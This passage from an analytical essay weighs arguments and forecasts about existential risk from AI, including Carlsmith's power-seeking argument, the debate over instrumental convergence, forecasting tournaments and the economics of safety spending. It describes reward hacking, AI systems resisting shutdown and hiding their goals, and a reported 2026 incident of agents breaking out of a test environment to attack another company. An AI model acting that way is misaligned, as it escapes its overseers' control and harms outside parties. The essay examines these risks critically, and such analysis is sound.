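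2. Companies and governments have strong incentives to build and use them (80 percent).
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways turn out to be much harder to build than systems that do, but that still look attractive to use (40 percent).
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power, causing perhaps more than $1 trillion in damage (65 percent).
5. People fail to correct the problem, and it grows until humanity has permanently lost control (40 percent).
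6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

The evidence for the third step comes from experience with training AI systems. Engineers cannot write down everything people value, so they reward a system for something easier to measure, and the system may learn to score well without doing what they wanted. In one experiment, an agent that was rewarded for seeing few dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head, so it saw none. A system can also learn the wrong behavior even when the reward is a good one. An agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys, and in a setting full of keys it kept collecting them and ignored the chests.

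The fourth step relies on an idea called instrumental convergence. Whatever a system's goal is, it will probably do better with more money and computing power, and it will do worse if somebody switches it off. A system could therefore seek power and resist shutdown even if it doesn't hate humans and nobody told it to.

People could then fail to correct a system because they can't easily inspect its goals, and a system with bad goals would have a reason to hide them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AFP that an out-of-control system might release new diseases or trick people into nuclear war, but stressed that this fear does not apply to current systems. Many tournament participants doubted that even an advanced system could kill everyone. They argued that millions of people live in remote places, that hunting them down would take a lot of resources, and that the rest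 of humanity would fight back, perhaps with AI of its own.

### Does useful power mean dangerous power?

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks the argument fails at the step about seeking power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) grants that power is useful for many goals but argues that it does not follow that most agents will pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. AI systems would have to lack such scruples almost completely for the takeover argument to work.

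A system's goals can differ from what we want without making it dangerous. A system that cared slightly too much about humans drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. Russell has imagined a superintelligent system that is asked to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so it can run more trials. Thorstad put this case to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which rejected the idea on the grounds that its aim was to save lives without causing needless harm. He argues that systems trained on nearly all of human writing are unlikely to misunderstand us as crudely as the agent that hoarded keys.

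This is a fair point about whether an AI would misunderstand people, but it is weaker evidence about the AI's motives. A system can correctly identify what people want without pursuing it, and one with hidden aims would have given Thorstad the same answer. He accepts that such a system would not announce its plans.

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will tend to seek power. The proof Thorstad examines, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, relies on counting possible preferences. For example, an agent might be able either to shut itself down for good or to enter a room and settle in any one of three places. Shutdown comes first in only a quarter of the possible rankings of these four endings, so three-quarters favour staying switched on. Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result, that for most ways of shuffling the rewards, an agent does at least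 as well by keeping more options open.

Thorstad replies with a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a closed world with many states in which the agent does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and the room still has three, the same counting implies that agents would choose Dreamland 97 times in 100. Agents might really choose it, which would give engineers an easy way to make them safe. Or they might treat its 97 similar states as one, but then counting states doesn't tell us much about shutdown either. Engineers also don't pick a system's goals by shuffling rewards at random, and a real agent acts on the goals it has, whatever most other possible agents would prefer.

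Thorstad's objections seem strong against the theorem but weaker against Carlsmith. Thorstad asks for evidence that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue catastrophic power, while Carlsmith's argument requires only that some of the systems in use do so. If enough systems are running, even rare failures become likely, though well-behaved systems might help contain the bad ones. A reader persuaded by Thorstad could lower the probability of Carlsmith's fourth step from 65 percent to 10 percent and keep the other steps unchanged. Carlsmith's overall estimate would then fall from 5 percent to 0.8 percent, which is lower than most of the specialists' figures but still about twice the superforecasters' estimate for extinction.

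### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raise a different objection. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity, which took decades to change the world because factories, laws and habits had to change too. Hospitals and banks take years to rely on a new model, however suddenly it appears. They argue that a more capable AI does not automatically gain power, because people decide how much to give it. A system that took its instructions far too literally would fail in small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones.

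If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the later steps of Carlsmith's argument become much less likely, since societies would have years to notice failures and correct them. They still see some danger, but they would rather prepare society to withstand many kinds of accident and misuse than build policy around a superintelligence.

Their argument depends on companies waiting until a system has proved trustworthy. Some tournament participants expected companies not to wait, because a firm that hands decisions to AI may beat a more careful rival. Jacob Coxon described the leading developers as "locked in a race to get there first", and Saeri and colleagues' experts gave such competition a 16.6 percent chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030. AFP also reported that Anthropic had dropped a promise to halt development if it could not control the risks, arguing that less cautious companies would otherwise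 dominate.

Slow adoption also gives little protection against an accident inside the company that builds the system. A model can be running in its developer's tests, with access to computers and the internet, twenty years before hospitals adopt it.

### What the 2026 incidents show

That possibility became real in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

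This is good evidence that developers cannot yet reliably keep their systems within the limits they set. It also weakens Thorstad's appeal to models' answers to moral questions, because current models can explain why one shouldn't break into another company's computers, and these agents still did so.

It is much weaker evidence for a takeover. An agent may exceed its authority to finish a task or score well on a test without pursuing power for its own sake or any plan beyond the test. The agents caused nothing close to a million deaths, and people regained control. AFP reported that OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August, then resumed under tighter controls. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say this is how a normal technology becomes safer. A worried reader could answer that the correction worked because these systems were not capable enough to prevent it,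 and that we only hear about the breakouts somebody detects.

The incident should make us more confident in Carlsmith's step that well-behaved systems are hard to build. It is much weaker evidence for his step that people would fail to correct a far more capable system. Optimists and pessimists both expected some accidents, so one of this size does little to settle their disagreement.

### Why the forecasters did not converge

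In the 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters shared evidence and argued for four months but did not end up with similar numbers. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views, even though participants could earn money by persuading others.

The organisers tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Eleven were worried about AI and eleven, mostly superforecasters, were sceptical. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. According to the Forecasting Research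 Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the remaining gap.

Both groups expected AI to become highly capable. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, and the worried group gave 88 percent. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The groups were closer on whether AI would do severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years, such as a major fall in population or widespread misery. The worried group gave this a 40 percent chance, and the sceptics 30 percent.

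When an estimate multiplies the probabilities of many steps, moderate disagreements about each step can produce a large disagreement about the result. Suppose one person gives each of Carlsmith's six steps a 60 percent chance and another gives each 40 percent. The first person's overall estimate is 0.6^6, or 4.7 percent, and the second's is 0.4^6, or 0.4 percent, a more than elevenfold difference. These results are not far from the 3 and 0.38 percent that the tournament's AI specialists and superforecasters, respectively, gave for extinction.

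Estimates also depend on which outcome people think has to be argued for. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments about the future. The worried group started from the fact that humans, as a more intelligent species, drove many large animals to extinction. One reader of the results noted that the worried participants also saw survival as the outcome that "requires many things to go right". Anyone who starts from that view will multiply the probabilities of the steps to safety and get a small probability of survival, rather than of catastrophe.

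Garfinkel thinks these starting points matter so much because the risk from AI is hard to study. Climate scientists have tested models and a long temperature record, while people who worry about AI rely on analogies and abstract arguments, so the evidence cannot change anyone's initial estimate much. He adds that people might first assign a 10 percent chance to many frightening possibilities. If they could study each one properly, they would usually become less worried, but they can't yet do this for AI, so the worry stays. That worry can still be rational, since the 10 percent estimate already includes the chance that the fear is mistaken.

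Karger and colleagues suspect that part of the reason is that participants looked for confirmation of what they already believed, particularly on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. The participants who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the AI specialists, the best fifth at this put the risk of extinction at 0.24 percent instead of 3 percent, although that was only five people. Hadshar cautions that superforecasters may have predicted others' answers well mainly because they form a small social circle and know one another's opinions.

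Estimates of tiny probabilities also depend on how the question is worded. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), an online forum post, notes that when the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction, their estimates differed by a factor of 750,000 depending on whether it asked for a percentage or for odds. An employee of the institute thought this would affect experienced forecasters much less. That seems likely, but even a small fraction of such an effect could explain a tenfold gap.

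Events could narrow the disagreement, though probably not soon. The sceptics in the 2023 project said that real demonstrations would do more than theory to change their minds. One of the best questions the groups found was whether independent testers would discover by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The Hugging Face attack is the same general kind of evidence, but it does not answer that question. The groups expected even a clear answer to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap.

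The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall on the 38 short-range questions resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve, superforecasters more so. That is a reason to raise their estimates of the danger somewhat. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters who assumed that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070 raised their chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent. But AI specialists who made the same assumption went from 2 to 6 percent, so the two groups would remain far apart even if they agreed on how fast AI was coming.

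## What reducing the risk is worth to people alive now

Many arguments for putting AI safety first depend on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. But an AI catastrophe would also kill people alive today, and governments already have a standard way of deciding how much to spend on protecting them. Even a reader who doubts that unborn generations matter can use that method to work out how much to spend on AI safety.

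### The price of a small risk

The method relies on the value of a statistical life, which is the money people give up for small cuts in their risk of death, expressed per death avoided. It doesn't measure what they would accept in exchange for certain death. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million and prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $10 million.

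In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley explain where such figures come from. European agencies tend to ask people what they would pay for a lower risk of death. American agencies mostly look at how much extra employers have to pay for dangerous work, and researchers can also study what people spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets. For 2021, the US Department of Transportation used a figure of $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

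In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) values a life at a round $10 million. Removing a 1 percent risk of death is then worth 0.01 × $10 million, or $100,000 per person. That is more than a year of US GDP per person, which is about $86,000 according to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school.

The $100,000 is a single payment to protect perhaps 40 remaining years of life. If the danger will come once in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones suggests spreading the cost over that time, which gives roughly 5 to 10 percent of income a year. That figure assumes the money removes the risk completely, and it would be lower if the money removed only part of the risk.

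### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones uses the Covid-19 pandemic to show that a country will make sacrifices of this size. Faced with a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP by working, shopping and travelling less. Many AI researchers put the risk from AI higher than 0.3 percent, so he thinks a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. In 2020, he and two colleagues estimated that Americans would have paid 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming it would kill 0.44 percent of them.

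He also says that the comparison is imperfect, because the pandemic was fairly short and there is little reason to think that 4 percent was the right amount to give up. People in 2020 could also see the hospitals filling up, and they knew that staying at home would lower their chance of infection. Anyone deciding how much to spend on AI safety has much weaker evidence, both about the danger and about whether the money would help.

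### Jones's model

In Jones's model, a typical person lives through one dangerous period and divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk. At the end of the period, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't, and the survivors enjoy the rest of their lives. The person should keep spending on safety until another dollar would buy less extra chance of survival than it is worth. That gives the formula

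s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of income spent on safety, δ is the risk, and v is the value of the person's remaining life in years of consumption. The remaining term, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Average American consumption is about $56,000 a year, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of it. If the risk is 1 percent and η is 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018, which means spending about 1.8 percent of GDP.

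For his main results, Jones replaces that fixed η with a curve on which each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. In his baseline, the risk is 1 percent over ten years if nobody spends anything to reduce it. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, cutting the total to 0.75 percent. A second year's GDP would cut it to 0.625 percent. He places no value on future generations.

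| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The dangerous period lasts 5 years | 16.9% |
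| The dangerous period lasts 20 years | 10.2% |

More effective spending can lower the best share, as it does in the 80 percent case, because a smaller budget achieves most of the possible reduction in risk.

The best amount to spend is zero if even the first dollar buys safety worth less than a dollar. In the model this happens when the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, or when spending is only a fifth as effective as in the baseline. To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including a risk anywhere between 0 and 2 percent. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in almost all the others. When he allowed risks of up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent. Jones told Gilson that he could not give an exact figure, but that "the right number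 is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

### Checking the result

These shares are hard to reconcile with the simple calculation that Jones started from. In the baseline, according to Jones's August 2025 slides, spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, that cut of 0.25 percentage points is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's GDP is $86,000 per person. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $136,000 per person, and the resulting cut of a third of a percentage point would be worth about $33,000.

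The gap seems to arise because Jones compares the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption, with only one year of the income they give up. In the baseline, they give up that income for ten years. Counting all ten makes the cost ten times as large, and optimal spending in the baseline falls to zero, because even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

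So the percentages in the table are probably much higher than the assumptions behind them imply. The underlying method still works as a simple test for any budget. Spending 1 percent of GDP for one year costs each American $860. At $10 million a life, that is worth doing if it lowers everyone's risk of death by at least 0.0086 percentage points, or about 1 in 12,000.

Whether AI safety work could pass that test depends on how effective it is, which nobody has measured. Jones guesses at its effectiveness and varies the guess widely. On his curve, the first billion dollars is also hardly more useful than the thousandth billion. If the first few billion paid for obvious precautions that nobody has taken yet, they could do far more good than the curve implies. In the same slides, he calls $100 billion a year, a third of 1 percent of GDP, "straightforward to justify", but that too depends on what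 the money would buy.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley consider a much cheaper programme. In their chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), they argue that the American government should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They use the cost-benefit analysis that agencies apply to road safety and pollution.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates of the risk from AI and engineered pandemics over the next hundred years, plus his 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17 percent over the century, or 1.85 percent per decade. The average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident. The estimate for AI may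 be too high, because Ord's 10 percent includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

Their programme includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new germs, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Calculating the value of that reduction takes four steps.

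1. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion out of 9 billion people gives each American a 5-in-9 chance of dying, so the programme lowers each American's risk by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Government analysts count future benefits for less than present ones. At 7 percent a year for ten years, the highest rate that regulators use, the value falls to $646 billion.

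The benefits therefore exceed the costs even under cautious assumptions, and about 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk is more realistic. If the cut is that large, each life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3 percent, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

The weak point is the 0.1-point cut. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit our present evidence, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. They call this a low bar, and it means removing about a twentieth of the risk they estimate. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave lower estimates. Spread evenly to 2100, their forecasts for all causes come to about 0.13 percent per decade for extinction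 and 1.2 percent per decade for the death of a tenth of humanity. An event that kills 5 billion people falls between the two in severity, so a 0.1-point cut might require the programme to remove between a twelfth and three-quarters of the risk.

AI safety is easier to justify than the whole package because it accounts for little of the cost. In Shulman and Thornley's breakdown, more than 90 percent of the money goes to preventing pandemics, and at most $10 billion goes to AI safety and governance. By the same four steps, $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1 in 65,000. The superforecasters' forecast of extinction from AI works out at about 0.05 percent per decade, and even on that figure, the work would need to remove only about a thirtieth of the risk. Yet Shulman and Thornley put current spending on catastrophic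 risk from AI at less than $100 million a year, based on an estimate for 2020.

Shulman and Thornley also accept that cost-benefit analysis limits how much a government should spend. If a programme cost $1 trillion and achieved the same 0.1-point cut, the United States should not pay for it alone, though it might be worthwhile for a group of countries sharing the bill. Cost-benefit analysis also justifies almost no spending on refuges where a few survivors could wait out a catastrophe and rebuild, because refuges would save so few of the people now alive. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges only as far as citizens were willing to pay for them out of concern for others. At $5 a person, that would come to $1.65 billion a year. They think a democratic government should respect this limit, since most voters would reject heavy sacrifices for people who may never exist.

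### The Marshall Plan's share

The Marshall Plan cost the United States a little over 1 percent of its output a year for about four years. Jones's average of 8.1 percent is nearly eight times that share. Shulman and Thornley's programme, at $40 billion a year, is about an eighth of the Marshall Plan's share, and the AI part of their programme is around 0.003 percent of GDP.

According to Gilson, 1 percent of GDP is now more than $310 billion a year. Four years of spending at that rate would cost each American about $3,440. To justify that cost at $10 million a life, the programme would have to lower each person's risk of death by 0.034 percentage points, or about 1 in 2,900. That is about a thirtieth of the danger if AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the coming decade, but more than two-thirds of it if the chance is 0.05 percent. Someone who trusts the superforecasters could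 support spending a billion dollars a year on AI safety and still reject a programme on the scale of the Marshall Plan.

The Marshall Plan shows that a democracy can spend about 1 percent of its output for several years on a problem that mostly affects foreigners. Comparing that share with the figures for AI can't show which problem is bigger, because the Marshall Plan's share is what Congress agreed to spend, partly for political reasons, while the AI figures are estimates of what would be worth paying, whether or not any legislature would approve it.

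A fairer comparison would be with what the Marshall Plan was worth to Americans in 1948. World War II had killed about 0.3 percent of them. If, for illustration, the Plan lowered the chance of another war as deadly by 10 percentage points, it would have cut each American's risk of death by 0.03 percentage points. If Americans in 1948 had valued their lives as highly relative to their incomes as they do now, that cut alone would have been worth about 3.5 percent of a year's GDP, which is most of what the Plan cost. An atomic war might have killed many more, and this estimate leaves out the benefit to Europeans. So the post-war problems might also have justified spending much more than 1 percent of GDP.

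### When everyone could die at once

The studies behind the $10 million figure mostly concern risks of around 1 in 10,000 to one person at a time. Using it for AI means applying it to a risk perhaps a hundred times as large. People who would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk cannot pay $10 million to escape certain death, so the amount they would pay per unit of risk has to fall at some point. For a 1 percent risk, the $100,000 is already more than many households could find. Jones's model allows for this by making each further dollar of lost consumption reduce well-being by more than the last.

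A miner who accepts extra pay for dangerous work expects his family and his country to outlive him, so his wages don't measure what he would pay to stop them all dying with him. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones points out that his method treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies, because each person's risk is the same. Many people feel that the chance of everyone dying is worse. British and American officials have recommended placing a higher value on avoiding deaths from cancer than from accidents, because cancer is usually a worse way to die. Shulman and Thornley, who cite these recommendations, suggest that the same applies to deaths from nuclear winter and engineered plagues.

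Both points suggest that $10 million is too low for a catastrophe, but limited incomes suggest that it is too high for a large risk. Nobody has measured which effect is bigger. The answer hardly matters for budgets of a few billion dollars, because the cost to each household is small and the estimated benefits exceed the total cost by a wide margin.

### What living people could gain from AI

People alive today might also gain a great deal from advanced AI, and those gains make some risk worth taking. In a 2023 paper, Jones calculates how large a one-time risk of extinction a society should accept for AI that raises economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. The limit depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value slowly, the society should accept a risk of up to 35 percent. On two assumptions that Jones finds more plausible, in which it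 loses value faster, the limit is 4.9 or 1.9 percent. If AI also halves the ordinary death rate, those two limits rise to 29 and 26.5 percent, because extra years of life don't lose their value in the way that extra consumption does.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it still raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, launching it would still raise life expectancy at any risk below one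 third.

This compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom lets safety improve over time, the best plan is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) likewise finds that the case for accepting a high risk weakens once Jones's model includes economic growth from other sources and pauses for safety work.

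Olle Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead* calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In an online discussion of Bostrom's paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a reader objected that existing people care not only about their own years of life but also about their children living and the world continuing. Bostrom replied that he would not defend caring only about one's own years of life as the correct view, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view.

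The possible benefits of AI strengthen the case for safety work that leaves its pace unchanged, because a catastrophe would also deprive people of the longer and richer lives AI could have given them. But the same benefits count against delay. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, which comes to 62 million a year, about as many as World War II killed. If superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, postponing it for a year is worthwhile for people alive now only if the delay cuts the chance of killing all 8.2 billion of them by more than about 0.76 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent could reasonably expect a year of safety work to achieve that, but if the risk is 0.4 percent, even eliminating it would not be enough. If AI would save fewer lives, a smaller reduction in risk would justify the delay.

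### Nuclear war and pandemics

None of these calculations applies only to AI. Jones says his framework would apply just as well to asteroids or climate change, and Shulman and Thornley include nuclear war and pandemics in their programme from the start. For people alive now, the calculations depend on how many of them would die, regardless of whether humanity recovers a thousand years later. This particularly strengthens the case for work on nuclear risk, because the relevant figure is then Ord's 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war, which is fifty times his figure for a nuclear war that permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

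The case for reducing pandemic risk can draw on the historical record, while the case for AI safety requires forecasting an unprecedented event. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, which is a yearly risk of about 1 percent. Lowering that risk by a fifth, or 0.2 percentage points, would be worth $32 billion a year (0.002 × $16 trillion), which is more than their pandemic measures would cost.

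For people alive now, the ranking depends on the forecasts and on how much each dollar reduces the risk. AI ranks first on Ord's figures. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely to cause mass death, so a voter who trusts them and cares only about people alive now would rank nuclear war above AI, unless AI safety work turned out to be cheaper or more effective.

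## What changes when future generations are counted

If AI killed everyone, about 8.2 billion people would die and nobody would be born after them. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis counts the deaths and mostly ignores the missing births. Longtermism is the view that effects on the distant future are a key moral priority. Longtermists who also count the missing births usually conclude that these make up nearly all of the loss.

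### The argument

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates what humanity loses by delaying the settlement of other stars. Even on its lowest estimate, settling nearby galaxies one second sooner could allow more than ten trillion additional lives.

Bostrom nevertheless concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the possible future lives, whereas extinction loses all of them. He estimated that lowering the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If all future lives count, a one-year delay is therefore worthwhile even if it cuts the risk by only a ten-millionth of a percentage point. If only people alive now count, it has to cut the risk by 0.76 percentage points.

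*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) argues that what makes one option better than another is mainly its effects on the far future. The argument builds on Bostrom's and has six steps.

1. A person's welfare matters equally whenever that person lives.
2. If humanity survives, far more people will probably live in the future than are alive now.
3. The effects of most actions fade, but a few outcomes last. Extinction is permanent, and a world ruled by an AI system could stay that way for as long as civilisation exists.
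4. People can now change the probability of these lasting outcomes, at least slightly.
5. The value of doing so is the change in probability multiplied by what is at stake.
6. So much is at stake that even a small change in probability is worth more than anything the same money could do for people alive now.

### A modest future

Greaves and MacAskill think we should expect at least a trillion trillion future lives, mostly because people might settle other star systems or create conscious computer programs. But they also test their argument on a much smaller future, in which humanity never leaves Earth, lasts another million years, as a typical mammal species might, and has 10 billion people in each century. Over those 10,000 centuries, there would be 100 trillion lives.

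They then assume a 0.1 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1 percent of such catastrophes. The money therefore lowers the risk by 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. If only the 8.2 billion people now alive count, that saves 82,000 lives on average, at about $12,200 each. If the 100 trillion future people count too, it saves a billion lives on average, at $1 each.

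For comparison, Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bed nets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000. AI safety work is about a third as effective as bed nets if future generations aren't counted, and 4,000 times as effective if they are.

Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence on what AI safety work achieves. Assuming the same modest future, $100 spent on preparing for pandemics saves 0.02 lives, slightly fewer than the 0.025 saved by spending it on bed nets, and $100 spent on finding the remaining large asteroids saves only 0.00003. So with a modest future, the argument depends on AI, where the evidence is weakest. Still, their two guesses would together have to be 4,000 times too high for bed nets to save more lives for the same money, and the 0.1 percent is lower than the superforecasters' 0.38 percent for extinction from AI.

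### Parfit's three outcomes and the war

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the reverse.

With today's population, the first war, which kills 99 percent of people, would kill about 8.1 billion. The second would kill the remaining 82 million as well, roughly the toll of World War II. Counting only these deaths, the step from peace to the first war is 99 times worse than the step from the first war to the second. If we add the 100 trillion future lives, the second step is about 12,000 times worse than the first. This assumes the 82 million survivors of the first war could rebuild. If they couldn't,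 the first war would itself be an existential catastrophe.

By 1950, the world had around 2.5 billion people, more than when World War II began. In a longtermist calculation, the hunger and displacement of 1945 therefore matter very little compared with extinction, unless they permanently changed the course of history. That sounds callous, but Greaves and MacAskill say they don't consider what we can do for people alive now small in any absolute sense.

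Who won World War II could have mattered for longer than the damage did, but dictators die and their regimes usually fall. Greaves and MacAskill worry that AI could remove these limits on how long a dictatorship lasts, because an AI police force and army could prevent every rebellion and coup, and a dictator could hand power to a system that pursued his goals indefinitely.

It is harder to judge how much preventing nuclear war after 1945 mattered for future generations. In 1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs and nobody else had any, so a war then could have killed millions without threatening humanity's survival. By the mid-1980s the two superpowers had more than 60,000 warheads, and some scientists feared that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. On Toby Ord's figures, there is about a 1 in 50 chance that humanity could not recover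 from a full-scale nuclear war.

The remaining one in 50 is enough to make nuclear war comparable to AI. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1 percent, the same chance that Greaves and MacAskill assume for an AI catastrophe. Spending $1 billion to remove 1 percent of the nuclear risk would therefore also save a billion lives on average. A longtermist official in 1946 who foresaw the larger arsenals would have put control of the bomb far ahead of the Marshall Plan. If money reduces both risks equally well, AI ranks above nuclear war only because it is more likely to end humanity's future. It is a hundred times more likely to do so on Ord's figures and five times more likely on the superforecasters'.

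Counting future generations also affects what people should accept to avoid a nuclear war. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (1986) described someone who would rather live under Soviet rule than die. That person might accept a higher chance of Soviet domination in return for a lower chance of nuclear war, as long as the increase was not much larger than the reduction. If the war could also prevent every later generation from existing, a much larger increase would be acceptable, unless Soviet rule would also be permanent.

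### Do people who may never exist count?

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Extinction would cut short the lives of living people, but it would harm none of the 100 trillion who never came to exist. Bostrom accepted in 2003 that someone with this view would treat extinction mainly as the loss of about 40 years for each living person, unless living people might live long enough to benefit from settling space. He put that loss in the same range as world poverty and disease, which would make reducing the risk a "very important but not completely dominating concern".

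Greaves and MacAskill reply that AI could ruin the future even if the future remained populated. If an AI system or a dictator took permanent control, huge numbers of people or conscious machines might still live under that rule, and preventing it would give the future's inhabitants better lives. People can care about that without believing that creating extra people is good.

The non-identity problem is a weak point in this reply. Almost any large event changes who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations, a world under a permanent dictator would contain different people from a world without one. The dictator's subjects could not complain that he made them worse off, since without him they would never have been born. On the narrowest person-affecting views, neither world is better. Greaves and MacAskill consider such views implausible for this reason, and most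 people would probably agree that the dictator's world is worse.

The alternative, simply adding up welfare, implies that some enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. He looked for a theory that avoided it, solved the non-identity problem and gave acceptable answers in all other cases, but he did not find one.

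Someone can agree that safeguarding the future would have the best results and still deny that we must do it. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects the idea that when the stakes are high enough, people ought to do whatever is best, regardless of their other duties and their own lives. He also thinks that, because of the non-identity problem, we may not be able to infer what we ought to do from what would be best. If he is right, AI could be the largest problem even if no one is obliged to put it first.

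### Discounting future welfare

Government analysts discount future benefits partly because people will probably be richer, so a dollar will matter less to them. Pure time preference means giving welfare itself less weight just because it comes later.

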